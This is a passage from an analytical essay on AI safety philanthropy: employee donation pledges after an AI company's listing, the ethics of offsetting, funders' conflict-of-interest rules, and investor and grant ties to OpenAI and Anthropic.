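The $500,000 was company money and went to a food bank, a charity called GLIDE, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Also from company funds, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, committed $150 million to placing early-career workers in nonprofits, and given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

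Nobody seems to have published a total for what employees have given. Some may have started giving, because non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL reports that at least one co-founder planned to donate within weeks.

Even after the restrictions end, the money may reach organisations slowly. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity. The donor can take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later, and American law sets no minimum annual payout for the account. An employee could honour a pledge in 2027 and leave the money in the fund until 2035.

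### Whether a donation makes up for the job

Offsetting, or donating to reduce the same kind of harm as one's work causes, succeeds if the donation does at least as much good as the harm the worker adds beyond what a replacement would have done:

Net effect = (D ÷ c) − k × (w − r)

Here D is the donation and c is the cost of one unit of safety work. The engineer adds w units of capabilities progress, and the runner-up for her job would have added r. It takes k units of safety work to make up for one unit of capabilities progress.

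Take the engineer from the replaceability example, who adds 10 units a year where the runner-up would have added 8. Suppose she gives $200,000 a year, safety work costs $100,000 a unit, and k is 1. Her donation pays for two units of safety work and her job does two units of harm, so she breaks even. The other rows change one thing at a time, starting with a three-for-one match:

| Case | Safety work funded | Harm done | Net effect |
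|---|---|---|---|
| No match, k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three-for-one match, k = 1 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Same match, but the runner-up would otherwise have left a rival's post empty | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Same match as in the second row, but k = 10 | 8 | 20 | −12 |

The engineer knows how much she donates, and she can estimate the price of safety work from nonprofits' budgets. She has to guess what the runner-up would have done, but in this example her guess only changes the progress she adds from 2 units to 10.

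The value of k has no such limits. Someone who welcomes faster AI, as Berger and Oehlsen do, might set it at zero and have nothing to offset, while someone who thinks faster AI will probably kill everyone might set it at 1,000, and then no salary is large enough. Because k determines the answer and nobody can measure it, the result mostly reflects the opinion the engineer started with.

It can still show that an argument is selective. An engineer who says that someone else would have done her job should also ask whether that person would have donated. If half of the likely runners-up would have given as much as she does, she can count only half of her donation. She should also subtract whatever she would have given from another salary. If she left safety work to take the job, she should also subtract the 3 units that safety work lost.

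Whether a donation counts as offsetting in this sense also depends on the cause it supports. Abramovitch mentioned his gifts to animal welfare when he defended his investment in Mechanize. Those gifts may well do more good than an AI safety grant would, but they aren't offsetting because they don't make AI safer. The same is true if an Anthropic employee gives everything to malaria prevention.

### What philosophers say about offsetting

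Much of the philosophical debate is about carbon emissions. In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome argues that emitting greenhouse gas is an injustice to the people it harms, but that a person can avoid this by preventing equal emissions elsewhere. The gases mix in the atmosphere, so the person's overall contribution is zero.

A donation to safety research can't exactly offset the harm an engineer may do through her work at an AI company. The research she funds may fail, and nobody can take back a training method that her company already uses. The harm may also happen years before her donation reaches anyone.

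*Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), by Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, considers a case similar to that of an AI company employee who donates to safety research. Someone exposes others to too much risk and then reduces risk by the same amount, which Barry and Cullity conclude is sometimes permissible. Extinction would affect everybody, so the people the employee endangers are the same people her donation protects. In that respect, her offset is better than many others. But a translator who loses her job to a language model gains very little from a donation to research on deceptive AI.

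Tyler John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson are more sceptical of offsetting in *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting*. They argue that ordinary carbon offsets neither reverse the original harm nor benefit the people who suffer it. They also argue that a theory that still approved of these offsets would have to either let people offset any wrong, however terrible, or draw an implausibly sharp line between wrongs they can offset and wrongs they can't. Askell joined Anthropic in 2021, but the paper's argument is about carbon rather than AI.

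This objection is strongest against someone who believes her job is seriously wrong. She could resign and donate from another salary, so the donation doesn't explain why she stays. Someone who believes the job is good doesn't need an offset. Offsetting makes the most sense for people in between, who think their work probably does a little harm.

### Whether the field should expect donations

The best argument for expecting donations is that safety work needs the money, whether or not donating offsets any harm. At the price on 23 November, employee pledges and the match were worth about $70 billion. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $700 million, more than a third of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to spend in all of 2026.

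A donation may also show that someone who joined an AI company with the stated aim of making AI safer meant it, especially if they give up half of their equity. Giving nothing doesn't show insincerity, since a person may have debts or relatives to support. The founders' pledges are weaker evidence of sacrifice than their size suggests, because if they keep 20 per cent of their equity, they will still have an average of $4 billion each at the listing price.

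Supporters could point out that donations take back some of the profit from capabilities work, although they take it from the worker rather than the company. Unlike a surcharge, donations cost the company nothing, because an engineer who donates half her salary still does all of her work.

Critics worry that giving money makes people feel entitled to do harm, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found that people behaved somewhat worse after doing something good, but Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott concluded in 2019 that selective publication had probably inflated the effect. These findings are weak evidence that an engineer who donates will become careless at work.

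Donations may improve a company's reputation. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* reports that critics see AI companies' gifts and pledges as an attempt to win goodwill while the public is worried about AI. Anthropic says that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance profit with the public interest. A food bank does nothing wrong by accepting the money, but the public can't judge from its thanks whether the company's models are safe.

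A formal requirement would be harder to defend than a general expectation. An office that admitted engineers only if they gave 10 per cent of their pay to safety groups couldn't justify that figure, because nobody knows k. Members might still conclude that an engineer who had given the 10 per cent had done enough.

### Depending on the share price

Like grants from the OpenAI Foundation, employee donations give safety groups a reason to want an AI company to do well. Suppose an Anthropic employee promises 100,000 shares to a nonprofit. They were worth $97.17 each at the end of the first day of trading and $87.64 two trading days later, so the gift shrank by:

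100,000 × ($97.17 − $87.64) = $953,000

A nonprofit might hesitate to criticise a company whose shares it has been given or promised, but one safety report will rarely change the value of a $1.5 trillion company much. Selling shares as soon as they arrive removes the problem for those gifts, but not for gifts that donors have only promised.

The donors themselves are probably a bigger concern. They know the company's leaders, many of them believe in its plans, and they may not want to fund attacks on it. Giving shares away doesn't make them neutral. The employee who had pledged half their equity admitted that having charitable money "riding on Anthropic's success" was still a source of bias. This bias may even be easier to accept than one based on personal gain, because wanting the share price to rise feels less selfish when charities will get the money.

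### How safety groups are planning for the money

Lightcone Infrastructure is a good example of why an organisation might be tempted to accept donations from people paid by AI companies. For 2026 it needed about $2 million, hoped to raise $3 million, and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. It said that many institutions that used to support it now gave less or nothing because of political or institutional constraints, so it relied on individuals.

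The organisation had mentioned that Anthropic employees might soon give a lot of money to the field. A reader then asked whether a few of them would cover most of Lightcone's costs after the listing, and thought it would be sad for Lightcone to close just before that happened. Another reader put the pay of senior technical staff at OpenAI at about $900,000 a year, including equity. If that is right, ten people on similar pay could provide the whole $2 million by giving this share of it:

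$2,000,000 ÷ (10 × $900,000) ≈ 22 per cent

The money would come from employees of companies that Habryka often criticises. Ten donors at one company would also be a much less secure source of funding than ten with different employers, because one critical post on LessWrong could offend all of them at once. Lightcone doesn't appear to have published any limit on gifts from AI company staff.

Other groups are more cautious about when the money will arrive than about where it comes from. KSL reported that nonprofits said they weren't counting on an immediate windfall. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending charitable money is hard and doesn't happen automatically. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier technology billionaires, few of whom, he thinks, have managed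 to give away most of their fortunes. A safety group that hires staff in 2026 because of a pledge could easily run out of money before the donation arrives.

METR's refusal of all such donations makes sense for an evaluator, but a group that trains students or runs a forum has less reason to refuse them all. It could cap donations from any one company's staff at a fifth of its income, though no safety group seems to have published such a cap. With an income of $3 million, the limit would be $600,000. The group could put anything above that into a reserve instead of refusing it, and spend the reserve if those donors stopped giving.

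Employees could also give through a pooled fund that doesn't tell grantees who contributed, so a nonprofit wouldn't know which donors a critical report might upset. The fund's managers would know, and they would have to keep that knowledge from influencing their grants.

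## Funders with shares in AI companies or personal ties to them

The manager of a pooled fund can hide donors' names from grantees, but she may have ties of her own, such as shares in an AI company, a past job at one, or a house shared with an applicant. Funders usually handle this with a conflict-of-interest rule that sets out what staff must declare and when they must stay out of a decision.

### How a conflict rule works

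Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* publicly summarises the current rules at the field's largest funder. Everyone who investigates or recommends grants keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their work. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. They update it at least once a year, and Coefficient's legal team decides what to recommend about each conflict.

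Suppose a grantmaker's close friend applies for $300,000. The grantmaker may only have to tell the people who approve the grant. If the legal team is more worried, it can ask for an independent reviewer or tell the grantmaker to stay out of the decision (recusal). The team considers how strong the tie is, how biased the decision could be or look, and whether anyone else could review the application. That last consideration matters a lot in a small field, so the same friendship might lead to recusal where there are 50 experts but only to disclosure where there are two.

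Staff also need approval before accepting outside pay and must declare any gift worth more than $50. Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes the grantee loyalty and may have to keep its secrets.

The rules on shares are harder to judge from outside. Coefficient's staff can't trade in companies on a restricted list, but the list isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes Anthropic. The trading ban also may not require staff to sell shares they already own. The policy doesn't cover donors, who have the largest holdings in this field.

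### Four sets of rules

The table compares Coefficient with two other funders and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit whose work includes AI policy. Only Coefficient's website has a current policy summary that covers most of these ties.

| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Draft and interim rules, 2020 to 2022; fund now closed | A past participant's account | In force when shared in 2023 |
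| Shares | Declare if relevant; no trading in restricted companies | Can't propose a grant to an organisation in which they have a substantial stake | No public rule found | Board policy covers financial interests |
| Former employment | Declare | Can't propose a grant to an employer from the past 12 months | No public rule found | Not in its public summary |
| Housemates | Not named, but may count as another interest | Declare and normally recuse | No public rule found | Not in its public summary |
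| Partners | Declare | Recuse | No public rule found | Declare if the partner has power over the organisation or its staff |
| Who judges | Legal team, with leadership | Chair of the fund | Fellow evaluators, by vote | Not in its public summary |

The Long-Term Future Fund changed its position on how much to tell donors about conflicts of interest. In 2019, managers described possible conflicts in the team's voting spreadsheet, and their colleagues decided whether they should withdraw. If a conflicted manager's vote affected the result, the fund described the tie in its public account of the grant. *Request for Feedback*, the fund's 2020 draft policy, kept this emphasis on openness. Managers would publish their conflicts but would rarely have to recuse themselves. The draft made an exception for romantic or sexual relationships with applicants, which would require recusal if they were current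 or had ended within the past year.

By January 2022 the fund had nearly reversed this. A manager with a conflict normally had to leave the discussion, skip the vote and give up access to the evaluation document, but nobody had to disclose the conflict publicly, and the manager didn't have to tell the chair what kind of relationship it was. Keeping these details private had some merit. One reader of the 2020 draft had warned that if the fund disclosed that a manager had taken psychedelics with a grantee, donors would remember little else. But donors could also no longer check whether managers were following the rules. A one-line note that a manager had stepped aside because of a personal tie would have been enough for that.

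The 2022 rules also covered cases where recusal would leave nobody competent to evaluate an application. If the only manager who understood a research area lived with the applicant, and no other good grantmaker was free, the fund might still rely on that manager after discussing it with senior staff, because it preferred a conflicted evaluation to none or to a much worse one.

The fund's last grants raise the same problem. Some of its remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform run by Oliver Habryka, who is also one of the fund's managers. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Lightcone waived its usual 5 per cent fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The fee would have been about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that the fund planned to put into the first round. A reader approved of the waiver but pointed out that fees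 were never the main concern. Many of the people who receive the money will be friends or former colleagues of those who give it. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor fund promises quarterly reports on what it supports and why, but it doesn't appear to have published a conflict policy.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn chooses outside evaluators, called recommenders, partly at random. They read the applications, declare their conflicts of interest, and vote on those conflicts at the first meeting. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in that round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Anonymity may protect recommenders from lobbying, but it also prevents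 outsiders from knowing whether one of them works for an applicant. Two of the named recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which itself raises money from safety donors.

Asking organisations to publish their conflict of interest policies sometimes works. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (Kaufman, 2023) listed organisations connected with effective altruism that mentioned having a policy but hadn't published it. Rethink Priorities shared its policies within hours, another group followed a month later, and Open Philanthropy had published a summary by April 2024. Peter Wildeford, who then co-led Rethink Priorities, thought the documents were fairly standard and that the real value came from spotting conflicts and enforcing the rules. He is probably right, but outsiders can't see whether the rules are enforced.

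### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also thought supporting OpenAI would probably do some good in itself. It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, but said it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

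The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

This disclosure was excellent, since few organisations would have told the public who lived with whom. But disclosure doesn't make a decision independent, and the person with these ties led the funder and took the board seat. Under Coefficient's current rules, the legal team could have asked for an independent reviewer or told Karnofsky to step aside, and Coefficient would have discouraged him from joining the board. That would have been awkward, because influence over OpenAI was the reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy could have sent somebody else, though that person might have had less influence over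 people who knew Karnofsky well.

In 2024 a critic argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had been so obviously bad from the start that everyone involved deserved much less trust. The critic thought the board seat had achieved little, since the board had failed to remove Sam Altman for good in November 2023. In the critic's view, OpenAI had also gained a reputation for safety, and the relationship had encouraged people to work there. The critic admitted knowing nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

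Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the grant's main purpose had not been to make OpenAI faster, and that the critic hadn't shown it was a bad decision at the time. When the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought he might well stay out. If he had, the same critics might now think the $30 million was well spent. This is a good argument against judging the grant by its result, although the critic answered that Open Philanthropy knew far more about OpenAI than the traders did.

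Another defender of the grant thought the real mistake was losing the seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that year. She was one of the directors who fired Altman, and she left when he returned. Karnofsky was right to step down because of his conflict, but doing so gave up the influence that the grant was meant to secure.

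It's also possible to estimate how much the money itself mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. If Open Philanthropy paid $10 million that year, its share of OpenAI's spending was:

$10 million ÷ ($7.9 million × 4) ≈ 32 per cent

The $30 million was a lot for one donor, and the critic was right to take it seriously. But other backers had pledged OpenAI $1 billion in 2015, though they had paid only part of it, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The approval that came with the grant probably mattered more than the money. As one commenter noted, many people who cared about safety spent years doing capabilities work at OpenAI, which must have been worth far more to the company than $30 million.

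The critic wanted objective third parties to review the major decisions of everyone involved. Others asked who these reviewers would be, and warned that the people who made the grant wouldn't talk openly to reviewers who had already blamed them. Coefficient doesn't appear to have published a review of the grant. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

### Investing in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares the following year. Karnofsky, the husband of one of Anthropic's founders, had advised Moskovitz to invest, according to one critic of these investments. A conflict policy for grants may not have applied, because Moskovitz was investing his own money. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board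 until 2024.

Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so any gains from a rise in the share price now go to charity, as they do for shares that employees have pledged. But Coefficient, which spends mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, still funds people who scrutinise Anthropic.

In a 2025 forum discussion, Tallinn said his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that he thinks Moskovitz does roughly the same. He gave three reasons. First, well-known AI founders can raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had declined. Second, he gives more when he is richer. Third, safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would be worth most.

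The last reason is the least obvious, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose he can put $10 million into AI shares or an index fund, AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if it advances quickly:

| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares become | $100m | $5m |
| Index fund becomes | $15m | $15m |

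Measured in millions of dollars of safety spending in the slow case, the expected values are:

- AI shares: (0.5 × 100 × 3) + (0.5 × 5) = 152.5
- Index fund: (0.5 × 15 × 3) + (0.5 × 15) = 30

The shares are a much better choice, provided he can sell them in time. If AI advances so quickly that he can't, the first figure drops to 2.5 and the index fund would have been better. When a reader asked whether he had taken any profit from Anthropic, Tallinn answered that being unable to sell investments was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. So his donations up to then had probably come mostly from other assets. Anthropic's listing should make selling much easier, but he doesn't seem to have announced what he will do with the shares.

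The example also assumes that the investment does no harm, which depends on Tallinn's first reason. His main critic in the discussion argued that Anthropic would have been harder to start without him and Moskovitz. Tallinn replied that the founders would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that he thought they didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit. The critic accepted that venture capitalists could probably have provided a few hundred million dollars.

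Tallinn conceded more about the approval his investment signalled. He thought it plausible that Anthropic had found its first recruits more easily because it could point to investors who shared its aims. If one of those recruits would otherwise have stayed in independent safety work, a venture capitalist's money would not have had the same effect. The replaceability argument therefore applies much less well to Tallinn's approval than to his money.

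Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn said that the concern about signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, around that time. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

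Tallinn also granted that his critics had a point about general policy, as opposed to a single purchase. One wealthy person who declines to invest changes little, but if everyone who worries about AI reasons as Tallinn does, AI companies can rely on a steady supply of sympathetic investors. Dai didn't accept this argument, although it supported his own choice. He doubted that people's decisions are similar enough to infer much about one person's reasoning from another's, and relied on ordinary ethics instead.

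The critic also argued that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise it later. Tallinn is not a clear example, since he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have included Anthropic's. Still, nobody can know what he would have said about Anthropic without the shares. The critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering jobs there could read them. Tallinn said that he could hardly remember worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good. That barely addresses the suggestion for AI companies, where he does have such worries. Publishing them would have little downside for him and make it easier to criticise the company later.

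### When most experts have ties

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, accused AI safety funders of relying on instinct. He had an interest in the matter, because his group had run out of money after several of those funders turned it down. But he had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored every application against written criteria and published the results.

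He looked up the AI grantmaking staff of five funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. Many came from research, and he suspected that warm relationships with researchers were subtly biasing their decisions. He also published his rejection emails. Open Philanthropy praised his group's thinking but doubted its political skills, without giving any scores or explaining how it had compared the group with others. Longview gave hardly any reasons.

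In reply, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately used people with different principles. Another grantmaker said that a project's value was so hard to estimate reliably that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess. A third worried that applicants would pursue whatever the funder measured, for example by scheduling many pointless meetings if it counted meetings with congressional staff.

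The first reply is wrong, since the critic could point to several foundations that publish scoring sheets. The other two are better. Nobody can count the catastrophes a research paper prevented the way a homelessness charity can count the people it has housed, and the critic admitted that feedback in AI governance is very limited. Detailed points would often be guesswork. But a funder can still write down what it is looking for and explain how an application falls short. The critic estimated that Open Philanthropy could do this for $600,000 a year, about half a per cent of its AI governance grants. Open Philanthropy published general criteria, but he couldn't tell how it had applied them to his group.

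Written reasons would also make favouritism harder to hide, because a grantmaker who wanted to help a friend would have to claim that the friend met a particular standard. Without them, everything depends on the conflict rule. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, asked managers to score applications from −5 to +5 and at one point funded those with an average above 2.9. Suppose two managers give 2 and 3, and a third, who is the applicant's friend, gives 5:

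- With the friend: (2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, so the fund pays
- Without the friend: (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so it doesn't

Recusal changes the result here, but only if the fund learns of the friendship and the other two managers aren't also friends of the applicant. Under the fund's 2022 rules, the third manager could still offer an opinion after recusal, as an outside reference would, and colleagues who respect that manager might raise their own scores.

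Disclosure alone is weaker still. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be smaller in a real fund, where grantmakers have reputations to protect and colleagues who know them well, but it is still a good reason not to assume that declaring a conflict resolves it.

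A conflict rule also can't deal with ties that everybody shares. If all the managers at a fund used to do research and none has worked in politics, they may undervalue lobbying even if they know none of the applicants. Nobody declares a common background, and if they all recused themselves, no one would be left to make the decision. Kaufman's own post shows how dense the network is. He disclosed that his wife worked at one of the organisations he discussed and sat on the board of another, and that his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy. Shlegeris, who defended the OpenAI grant, runs a nonprofit that Coefficient funds.

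Lightcone Commons tries to deal with these conflicts of interest by having evaluators compete. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka explains that each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much, and can read or watch the evaluators argue with one another. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. No evaluator or funder can block another's grant, so one person's grudge can't stop an applicant from getting funded.

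But the evaluators come from the same small field. They include Soares and Yudkowsky from MIRI and a senior member of Epoch's staff, and Habryka also hoped to recruit the head of a safety team at Google DeepMind, who had not agreed. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, whichever project gets it, so the fee rewards them more for impressing funders than for helping friends. Funders can allow for an evaluator's ties if they know about them, but Lightcone Commons doesn't appear to have a public rule on what evaluators must declare.

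For most grants, funders probably only need to declare ties and recuse the applicant's closest friends, since a second opinion on a $50,000 grant could cost more than the mistake it prevents. For a $30 million grant, a funder can afford to pay a reviewer from another field, who may know less about AI but has no close personal ties to the applicant.

### Agreements that staff could not mention

Some people don't declare a tie on a conflict form because they have promised to keep it secret. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees who wanted to be sure of keeping their shares had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. OpenAI dropped these terms that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

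Suppose a former OpenAI researcher had signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement, sold her shares, and two years later advised a fund on a grant to one of OpenAI's critics. She would have declared her old job and perhaps nothing else. The fund would have taken her for a well-informed and fairly neutral expert, but she couldn't have criticised OpenAI harshly in writing or explained why she was holding back.

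In 2022 someone raised these agreements with Karnofsky, who had left OpenAI's board the year before. He replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he had not signed one. Critics later said he could have asked his contacts there. That criticism seems fair, given why Open Philanthropy had wanted the board seat.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had barred criticism in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, and said that anyone who had signed such an agreement could say so and that it wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. California's new protections for safety staff wouldn't help someone who wanted to speak frankly to a grantmaker.

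In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI promises never to sign anything that would limit its freedom to comment on publicly available models, though it accepts confidentiality about unreleased ones. It also caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of its revenue. The promise covers only FAR.AI's own agreements, so a researcher it hires from an AI company could still have signed such an agreement in her old job.

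No safety funder appears to ask its staff and advisers whether they have signed agreements not to criticise particular organisations. A funder could add the question "Are you legally free to criticise this organisation?" to its conflict form. Someone who had signed a secret agreement could leave the answer blank, and the funder could then ask somebody else to review the grant.
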